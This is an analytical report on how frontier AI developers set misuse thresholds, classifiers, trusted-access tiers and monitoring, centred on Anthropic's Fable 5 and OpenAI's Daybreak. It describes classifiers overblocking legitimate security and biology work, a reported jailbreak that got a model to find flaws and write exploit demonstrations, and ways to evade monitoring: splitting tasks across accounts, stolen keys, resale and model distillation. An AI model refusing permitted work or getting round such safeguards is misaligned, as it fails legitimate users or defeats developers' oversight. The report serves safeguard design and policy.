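OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The document is also OpenAI's safety framework under California's frontier AI law, which uses the same two numbers to define catastrophic risk.

OpenAI then sorts models into tiers by capability. In cyber offence, a Tier 2 model removes the bottlenecks that stop small groups from attacking on a large scale, and Tier 3 matches the Critical threshold described earlier. In biology and chemistry, a Tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons, and a Tier 3 model could let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI may treat a model as having reached a tier if it can't rule that out.

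OpenAI says in its framework that it considers the scale and probability of harm and doesn't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. But the framework's section on accepting risk gives no acceptable probability. HSE's disaster limit gives both a scale, 50 deaths, and a probability, 1 in 5,000 a year. With only a scale, an outsider can't check whether OpenAI has kept to its own limit.

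The words "single incident" matter because misuse without model failure may consist of many moderate crimes. If 2,000 thieves each used a model to steal $1 million from a different company, they would take $2 billion in total, but no single theft would come near the threshold. OpenAI could still call that a severe harm, because the two numbers in its definition are only examples, but the numbers don't require it to.

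OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasons would no longer hold. For a dual-use service, those conditions should include growth in the number of users, since expected harm grows with it. The thresholds may also change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules in August.

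### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it set the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the safety margin and says the margin was much larger than for any earlier model. A request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Blocked cybersecurity requests and most biology and chemistry requests went to the older Opus 4.8.

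Under the blocking rule, a wider margin means a lower cut-off. One justification is that a more capable model can do more harm, which raises *H*. Another is that users can make a request look less suspicious than it is. If a jailbreak can make a classifier underestimate the probability of malice tenfold, a cut-off of 1% lets through requests with a true probability of almost 10%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1% restores the intended protection, but the classifier then blocks many more honest requests.

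A wide margin can also help against false context. A believable story can make a classifier less likely to flag a request, as a jailbreak can, but it achieves nothing if the developer blocks the whole topic. Fable 5 came close to this in biology at launch, so a user had little to gain by claiming to be a vaccine researcher, but the restrictions also limited real vaccine researchers.

At the launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is not a false positive rate, but a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took it to mean that about 5% of blocks or requests were mistakes, and then saw significantly more legitimate security prompts blocked in testing. Anthropic's figure and the practitioner's result can both be accurate, because an average across all users is a poor measure of the burden on the groups that the safeguards affect most. If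 security work made up 3% of sessions and biology 1%, classifiers that blocked all of those sessions would still trigger in only 4% of sessions overall.

Those groups complained loudly. The practitioner in SecurityBrief found that terms central to routine defence, such as the standard labels for known flaws, often set off the fallback. Security researchers wrote in an open letter that the guardrails had become "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said the filters were almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

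### Why Anthropic had to redeploy the model

Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of the government order described earlier. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, not only foreign nationals, because it couldn't verify nationality in real time.

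The Commerce Department's stated concern was broader than the Amazon report. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. These accounts describe a research finding and a feared use, but none reports an attack using the technique.

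Anthropic tested how much the bypass would have helped an attacker. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in this result, but the researchers behind the open letter also said other models could reproduce the findings. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen the research, said the researchers had asked the model to review code with known flaws and then write scripts to test the patches. CyberScoop quotes her as calling this work of finding, fixing and testing flaws "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security".

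By Anthropic's account, the bypass had reached only the safety margin. A wider margin blocks more harmless requests, which gives people more ways to get round the safeguards without gaining anything dangerous. Officials may not be able to tell these minor bypasses from serious ones. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, partly so that governments know when to act.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The blocking rule hardly supports this change. If an attacker can get the same help from many other models, *H* is close to zero, unless the technique would also have led to more dangerous answers. The new classifier makes more sense as a way to get the model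 back, since honest users couldn't benefit from it while it was unavailable.

In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that, to get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. None of the reported conditions defines a tolerable level of misuse, so Anthropic can't know in advance which finding would lead the department to reimpose them.

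### Narrowing the blocks

Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% on 7 August. It says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary margin, because users in every other field got the model sooner. But the size of the cut also shows roughly how much the margin overblocked, since Anthropic was willing, on review, to let Fable 5 answer most of the biology requests it had been turning away.

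Version 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this version, anyone may now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software. Defenders normally have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't, so having it suggests that a user is a defender and is harder to fake than a job title. It is weaker evidence for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too.

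Anthropic kept a wider margin on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. It reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but blocks requests more often than Opus 5. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* puts the reduction in false positives at 60% and quotes the company as saying that part of it comes from allowing vulnerability discovery. The figure therefore combines the effects of a more accurate classifier and a more permissive rule, and readers can't tell how much each contributed. A developer that publishes such a figure should also apply the new rule to the old classifier's results, so that the comparison uses one definition of a false positive.

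The system card also concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks compared with Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired throughout its capability tests and the older model would have answered instead. This is good evidence about requests that resemble the tests, but weaker evidence about an attack split into ordinary coding tasks, which Anthropic wants the classifiers to allow. The card also reports that the underlying model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, so a false claim that gets past the classifiers may be more likely to work.

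### Who may accept the risk

Third parties may lose more from misuse than the developer or its customers. For example, a company robbed by a thief who used a model never agreed to the cut-off that let the thief's request through. Someone has to accept that risk on third parties' behalf, and at present the developer usually does. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

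The case for leaving the decision with developers is partly practical. They know their models and users best, and they can change a classifier within weeks, as Anthropic did three times in the summer of 2026. Critics of state control can also point to the government's handling of Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested the model and approved its release before they restricted it. The Commerce Department relied on a legal power it had never used before, and export control experts doubted that the power covers models accessed over the internet. S&P Global (2026) reports that the decision had no interagency review, though the official who confirmed this said the law required none. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

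A strict classifier also puts third parties at risk. Nearly 150 security leaders signed the open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), and some experts feared that developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on. If a hospital's security team can't get help and an intruder gets in through a flaw it would have fixed, the block harms patients, who didn't consent to that risk either. Every classifier setting puts some third parties at risk, so their lack of consent can't by itself show that the developer should have refused.

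The argument against letting developers set the rate is that they have a conflict of interest. They earn money from answered requests, they estimate the uplift of their own models, and they bear only part of the harm when an estimate is wrong. For chemical plants, a public body usually sets the limit on the risk of death to neighbours, and the owner has to show that the plant meets it. Officials may also have intelligence about hostile states that a company lacks. And a government can add up risks across the whole industry, which no single developer can do.

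A national government doesn't represent everyone whom misuse could harm, though. A thief who uses an American model may rob a company in Portugal, whose owners have no vote in the United States. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to shut off the models as a "kill switch". They were worried about losing access, but Europeans also depend on Washington's decisions about which risks are acceptable.

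The complaints about June mostly concerned how the government decided, and some critics want more public control. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions may sometimes be warranted but need "a transparent, risk-based process with clear rules and consistent standards", and he called on Congress to create one by law. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

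It would probably be better for a legislature or regulator to set the limit on harm, including the tolerable probability of a catastrophe, and for developers to choose the classifiers and cut-offs that keep them within it. Developers would then show their evidence to an outside auditor. Because models change quickly, a legal limit on capability, such as a score on a hacking test, could soon be out of date. This is less of a problem for a limit stated in deaths and dollars lost, which can stay the same while developers adjust their cut-offs with every release to meet it.

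## Controls based on who the user is and what they do over time

When honest and dishonest users send the same requests, a developer can't meet a strict limit on harm by adjusting a classifier unless it refuses both groups. Anthropic reached this conclusion about biology in September 2026, writing after its description of the toxin cases that nobody can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, so "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through trusted access programmes, with filters still applied to the most dangerous content.

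The first part of this argument restates the information limit, and it holds only where the two groups' requests overlap. Not all requests do, since Anthropic's classifier learned to let through most ordinary biology questions. The second part needs separate support because it assumes that facts about users can distinguish people whose requests look alike.

### What a credential adds

If 1,000 people ask for the same penetration test and one of them is a thief, each request has a 0.1% chance of being malicious. At the earlier costs of $5 for blocking an honest user and $500 for helping a malicious one, the developer should refuse only when that chance exceeds about 1%. A developer who has only the text of the requests should therefore answer all 1,000.

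Now the developer adds an identity check. An honest user has a 95% chance of passing it, and a thief has a 5% chance. Among the people who pass, the malicious share falls to about 1 in 19,000. Among those who fail, it rises to about 1.9%, so the developer should block them. On average, blocking them prevents $475 of harm and costs about 50 honest users $250 in total.

A harder check can be worse, because failing it is weak evidence of bad intent when many honest people also fail. If 20% of honest users can't pass, perhaps because they lack the right paperwork, only about 0.5% of those who fail are malicious. Blocking them would cost honest users about $1,000 to prevent the same $475 of harm.

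In 2025, Wybitul proposed a system in which a classifier assigns the model's output to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the user receives the output only if they hold the credential for that category. Everyday content needs no credential. For high-risk content, a third party would verify the user's work email address and institutional affiliation. If the classifier is unsure about an output, the model continues and the system logs the exchange for later review.

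Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. Training would concentrate knowledge of virology, for example, in a small module, and the credential check would run whenever that module switched on. This would avoid relying on a separate monitor that is less capable than the model. The idea is theoretical, and Wybitul says it still needs testing in large models.

The design makes the classifier's task easier because it only has to recognise a request's subject, not infer the user's purpose. Wybitul expects the design to stop unverified users from splitting a harmful project into innocent questions. That should work if all the questions are about virology. It wouldn't have worked in the Moscow procurement case, where most of the pieces were price quotes and tender documents that no sensible scheme would restrict to verified users.

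The biological cases are a harder test for both Wybitul and Anthropic. The people involved were working scientists, some of them in state-supported programmes, and an affiliation check might only have confirmed who they were. A trusted access programme would probably have excluded them because of their country or institution. The developer would have been deciding which institutions it was willing to supply, because it can't determine a user's purpose. That reduces the dual-use problem but doesn't solve it. Wybitul calls the framework a first step, although the paper's title promises a solution.

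### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic first released Claude Mythos only to organisations whose identities were well established. In April 2026 the company judged that Mythos Preview was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and decided against a general release. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it provided the model for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

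The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. That count is good evidence that the model was useful, but it doesn't show how many flaws the partners fixed in time.

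In October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme to applicants and moved the Glasswing members into its most restricted tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that every tier includes Mythos models. An independent researcher could apply for a newer version six months after the first release to about 50 organisations.

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. These were the main rules at the start of December 2026:

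| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | No default limit on users in an organisation |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations only | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, reviewed jointly with the US government | 25 users |
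| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individuals aged 18 or over | Standard safeguards remain on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments and vulnerability research | Organisations only | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

A user's access tier can greatly change what they get from a model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that in OpenAI's internal test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. An impostor who gets through the checks gains the same benefit as an honest tester.

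### From identity check to revocation

**Identity.** An individual applying to Anthropic for access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. These checks connect an account to a person or company that the developer can ban by name. They also require honest users to spend time and hand over personal data. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but demand is delaying Red Team reviews.

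An identity check can also fail because of a technical fault, even if no impostor is caught. OpenAI found such a fault in its own verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and apologised. Users who received an email about the problem had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. A developer finds such faults only if it keeps auditing the process after approving users.

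Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence of their purpose. An established testing firm needs one piece of professional evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted work sample. In-house teams must document their company's security programme and their own expertise.

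This evidence shows that applicants do security work, but it doesn't show that they are honest. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. If the claim is true, the same person had both a real professional record and a criminal career. A developer that accepts bounty records as evidence should therefore limit the access it grants on that basis. Anthropic offers only Defense Access to bounty hunters who apply as individuals.

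**Capability tier.** Users should get only the capability their work requires, so that one mistaken approval does limited damage. Even approved OpenAI users have to switch on reduced refusals themselves. Anthropic tells organisations to keep each tier's access in a separate workspace, role or cloud account. This creates extra administrative work for honest users, and both companies warn that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked. If many testers apply for a higher tier to do routine work, the lower tier is probably too strict.

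Verified professionals can turn to crime, so the developer needs to log what they do. Anthropic requires organisations in its higher tiers to attest that they run background checks on employees, but these cover only the employees' past.

Records also help to detect stolen access. In one of Anthropic's September cases, an attacker used a stolen API key, a credential that lets software call the model, for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Defense Access now permits only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will permit no keys. A seven-day key would have given the attacker at most a week of access, unless the attacker could also steal its replacements. Honest customers have to rebuild software that relied on permanent keys.

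Resellers are harder to stop because the account holder cooperates. Both companies forbid members to share their access with outsiders without approval, and an organisation that exceeds Anthropic's user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. But ten people sharing one login count as one user. One sign of resale is an account used for unrelated kinds of work. The reseller in the virus-grant case served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

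**Review and revocation.** Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Revoking access doesn't undo the help a user has already received. By the time Anthropic banned the weapons group in Yemen, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. Banned users may also come back. The operator of the platform for biologists regained access within days, and a few weeks later was using subscriptions registered to new identities. Strong identity checks make returning harder, since the user needs a new identity with a matching professional record.

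Mistaken decisions can be hard to reverse. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. A developer could measure its error rate by having a second team review a random sample of refusals and revocations.

### People the checks leave out

Selective access gives developers power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, and that access to models has become a competitive advantage. A new testing firm with one employee can't meet Anthropic's requirement for two certified testers unless it has one of the stronger proofs, which established firms can get more easily.

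Foreign applicants face further obstacles. Anthropic says in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert capabilities or compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. These rules exclude honest people because of facts they can't change.

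Nationality would be an even cruder test. The US directive of June 2026 covered foreign nationals inside the country as well as abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Read literally, it barred a foreign engineer protecting an American hospital.

Biologists had to wait longer than security teams for a programme. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development queries, and that Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme. The policy limited scientists to Opus models in the meantime, whatever their credentials. They can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

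Both companies have offered money. OpenAI's February launch announcement, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, included $10 million in credits. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes OpenAI's September commitment of $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. Subsidies help a hospital that can't afford the service but not a researcher who can't pass the checks. Managed services may help some of those left out. Under Anthropic's rules, an approved firm's staff can use the model on a customer's behalf and hand over only finished work, so the customer doesn't need access.

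### Monitoring accounts and projects

Account-level monitoring evaluates all of an account's requests together. Project-level monitoring also links the accounts and sessions that contribute to one piece of work.

A user's identity and history can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Applied to accounts, the earlier figures mean that one in 100,000 is malicious, and that blocking one requires behaviour about 500 times as common among malicious users as among honest ones. No single request comes near that threshold, but each of a thief's requests might be of a kind that is 1.3 times as common among malicious users. If the requests provide independent evidence, the ratios multiply, and after 24 requests the combined ratio is 1.3^24, or about 540. If the thief spreads the 24 requests over eight accounts, the ratio for each is only 1.3^3, or about 2.2, so monitoring accounts separately doesn't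 detect the thief.

Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for attack drones. Eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work, so monitoring each account separately would have given no reason to flag those eight. Resellers cause the opposite problem, because one account mixes many people's projects and a harmful project may be lost among the others.

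The information limit still applies, because every ratio is 1 if a thief makes the same requests as an honest tester. Requests from one job are also rarely independent, so a developer that multiplies the ratios will be overconfident and flag honest users.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. To recognise a project, the developer has to keep users' conversations and sometimes let people read them. A security team's conversations may describe flaws the team hasn't fixed yet. Linking accounts through shared payment details or network addresses can also connect innocent colleagues to a suspect. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the default retention period for Mythos models as 30 days. That is long enough to investigate most break-ins, but a biology project can last for months, and the developer could see all of it only by keeping summaries or flagged material for longer.

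Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. They often have good reasons for wanting this, but the platform for biologists used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic plans a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, some customers who already have zero retention can keep it. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to zero-retention projects only with an arrangement it calls Private Safety Processing.

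Automated monitoring is better than none, but a person often needs to review ambiguous flags. Anthropic therefore restricts its programme on Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support human review. A developer that leaves records with the customer also has to make sure a dishonest customer can't alter them.

When monitoring fails, the developer often learns of it from someone outside the company. For example, a victim may report a break-in, and the developer then finds in its logs that the account responsible had been active for weeks without being flagged. The developer should record the time from the first harmful request to detection in every such case, because a growing delay is an early sign that attackers have learned to pass as ordinary users.

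### Proof that the owner agreed

Neither programme's published rules require users to prove that each target's owner agreed to the test. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. These rules give the developer grounds to ban a user who breaks them, but the developer still relies on the user's word that each new test is authorised.

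OpenAI has trained GPT‑6 Cyber to stay "within the scope that researchers set" for an authorised test (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). This should prevent accidents in which an honest tester's agent strays into a neighbouring network, but it does not stop a thief who writes the scope to include the victim's network.

The developer could get better proof from the target's owner, either by contacting the company at an address from a public register or by asking it to place a code on the system that only someone in control of the system could add. Anthropic already uses a similar method for a different purpose, requiring applicants who reach Claude through a cloud provider to run a command that shows they administer the cloud account. But an intruder who has already taken over a system may be able to place the code too, so contacting the owner separately is safer.

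The confirmed list of targets can then limit what the model's agent can reach. This would be a strong control because it doesn't depend on whether the model accepts the user's claims. Attempts to reach anything outside the list would be visible immediately, although some would be honest mistakes. A more serious failure would come to light when an owner denied agreeing to a test that the developer had recorded as approved.

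Honest testers would lose time, especially those who examine hundreds of systems. Some clients want the test kept secret even from most of their own staff, and many wouldn't want an AI company to know about it. Published bug bounty rules could serve as standing consent for the systems they list. The method also doesn't cover research on downloaded software, because a user can study a private copy without touching anyone else's system.

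### Answers that help defenders more

A developer can also limit what users receive from a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that risk is highest when a user can instruct the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. In Claude Security, for example, Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but the customer can't ask Mythos for a way to exploit the flaw.

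The same principle can apply in conversation. The safer substitutes that OpenAI described in May include checks for affected versions and rules for detecting an attack. These mostly help people who have a system to protect, so a thief gains little from them.

Some outputs favour defenders over attackers more than others do. A detection rule helps defenders almost exclusively. A patch also reveals roughly where the flaw is, which helps attackers if other organisations run the same software and haven't installed the fix. Claude Security is for code the customer owns, which reduces this risk, but a company's code usually includes open-source components that many others use.

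Partial answers hinder penetration testers, whose clients may not act until they see an attack work. These testers need the part that the developer withholds, so the developer has to offer them a route to fuller access. The developer can look for signs that this control is failing by tracking what users do about reported flaws. A user who collects many findings but rarely fixes any may be gathering targets, although many honest security teams also have long backlogs.

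### When open models catch up

None of these controls works on a model that people can download and run themselves. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards (quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*). In an action plan published in April, OpenAI also thought advanced cyber capability was unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long.

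Restrictions therefore delay misuse. In the earlier worked example, access checks reduced uplift from $35.6 million to about $3.6 million a year, preventing $32 million of harm a year. If an equally capable open model appears after six months, the checks will have prevented about $16 million. After that, they prevent almost nothing but still burden honest users. The delay is most useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the next open model will be able to find.

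Developers should therefore keep the strictest checks for what only their newest models can do, and relax the other checks as alternatives appear. OpenAI's rules roughly follow this pattern. Blue members get reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but need Red approval to get them on GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers should test the open models to decide when to relax a check, because a fixed timetable could relax it too early or too late.

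Weak controls on ordinary accounts can also shorten the delay. Anthropic says that Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training its own models, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. According to Anthropic's research, a model trained this way can gain dangerous capabilities even when the answers contain little about dangerous subjects, and Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, and it hasn't seen anyone try it against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. But if a laboratory copies a public model and releases the copy's weights, a vetting programme for the restricted model will lose value sooner.

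### Matching controls to cases

The classes below are the ones used for the recorded cases. The entries assume that the user depends on a hosted model and can't get the same help from an open one.

| Control | Deceived model | Model failure | Use the rules allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and purpose checks | Stop impostors who can't obtain credentials, but not dishonest professionals | Reduce the number of people who can exploit the weakness | Let the developer choose whom to supply, without proving their purpose |
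| Capability tiers | Limit what a successful lie can unlock | Limit the damage if the weakness is in a restricted capability | Let the rules differ between groups of users |
| Proof of the owner's consent | Tests the lie about authority directly | Helps if a separate system blocks unapproved targets | Little use where there is no owner to ask, as in toxin research |
| Account and project monitoring | Can reveal a harmful project made of ordinary requests | Can find the bad answers so that the developer can fix the cause | Can show that the rules need to change |
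| Partial answers | Reduce what the liar gains | Help if the product limits the output, not if the model has to refuse | Can replace broad permission with narrower help |
| Revocation | Ends further help to the liar | Removes one user, but others can exploit the weakness until the developer fixes it | Needs a changed rule or a separate breach, such as evading a region block |

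## Writing the model card and revising it after an incident

A developer that has chosen its rules and controls still has to tell outsiders what it permits and how much misuse it expects to remain, usually in a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), with a section listing a model's intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. They compared the out-of-scope entry to the warning on a toy that it isn't for small children. One of their sample cards, for a system that scores how toxic an online comment is, listed helping human moderators among the intended uses and fully automated moderation as out of scope.

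These entries work for readers who want to use a model properly. A thief will ignore the out-of-scope entry, and his request for a penetration test fits the intended-use entry. The "ethical considerations" section of the 2019 format is better suited to misuse like his. There, Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to identify who might be harmed, and how likely and how large the harm was, or to say that they couldn't determine this. A developer that followed this advice would have to estimate the misuse that its own rules allow.

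### What current cards disclose

Cards for the most capable models are now much longer and mainly cover capabilities and safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a review of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, proposes a useful test for them. An outside reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations, and then to some account of the residual risk.

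Anthropic still offers Fable to the public and Mythos to approved organisations, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The system card describes a biology exercise, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without Mythos 5.2 they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

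Those numbers help estimate one factor in expected harm, how much the model helps a skilled user, but they don't measure how many skilled users are dishonest. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model hasn't reached the company's next biology threshold, but complains that readers can't tell what result would have crossed it. Without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can check the decision.

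OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, with sections on threat modelling and safeguards as well as capabilities. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. It is good that OpenAI disclosed this, but moving a refusal boundary changes what the rules allow, so a reader comparing refusal rates before and after needs to know which requests went from allowed to refused or the reverse.

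An outside tester, the biosecurity group SecureBio, was more precise about which safeguards it had tested. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of some versions with full safeguards, some with the separate biological classifiers switched off, and some with no biological safeguards. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a model card that gave only their result would not have shown how much the early model relied on its classifiers.

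Google DeepMind spreads the information across several documents. Its *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, which the company updated on 13 October 2026. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card mentions work on jailbreak resistance under limitations and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable use. An older report, on Gemini 3 Pro, is more relevant here. In it, Google DeepMind describes estimating the expected harm from scenarios in which the model helps someone build a weapon. It calls the estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data, but uses them to decide which scenarios matter most. A developer could do the same for security testing with less guesswork, because there is more history to draw on.

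None of these results estimates how much permitted help goes to people with harmful aims. The most detailed account of what a model may do for security workers is also outside the model cards, in Anthropic's explanation of Fable 5's safeguards. It sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, with examples of each. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests but says it still blocks "a large fraction". A percentage would be more useful. A date on each rule would also help, because Anthropic allowed more searching for vulnerabilities two months later.

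### Stating what a result covers

Readers can easily mistake a true statement about jailbreaks for a statement about all misuse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, The Hacker News reported that an outside partner found that the model complied with no harmful single-turn requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences, and that it held up against 30 public jailbreak techniques.

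"Single-turn" means that each test was one message, so the result doesn't cover task splitting. "Harmful" means that somebody had judged the request unacceptable, so the result doesn't cover acceptable requests made for harmful ends. If four-fifths of a thief's requests look like ordinary work, as in the earlier worked example, the finding applies at most to the other fifth. A clean record in 100 tests is also much weaker evidence than a clean record in 1,000.

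The company's other launch results have similar limits, and none of them apply to a user who never encounters the safeguards. In one internal evaluation, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, but nobody tried to evade them. A bug bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

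A version of the zero-compliance claim that states its scope might read:

> An outside partner sent Fable 5 *N* single messages asking for prohibited help with cyberattacks, and tried 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. This result does not cover longer conversations, projects split into ordinary tasks, or permitted requests from users who lie about their purpose.

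The developer would replace *N* with the number of requests.

The second claim comes from the model's return in July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the new classifier blocks the technique behind the export controls "in over 99% of cases". Someone who remembers only the number may think that the safeguards now stop 99% of misuse. A safer wording would be:

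> The new classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts that use the one technique reported to us in June. We have not estimated how well it blocks other techniques, and it has no effect on misuse that needs only permitted requests. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the previous classifier did.

Some claims are harder to fix because their meaning depends on how the developer scored the test. At the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, a category that includes cooperating with a user's misuse. If the graders counted only cases where the model could have recognised the misuse, a model could score well while helping every user who lied convincingly. The card should explain which facts the graders used to identify misuse.

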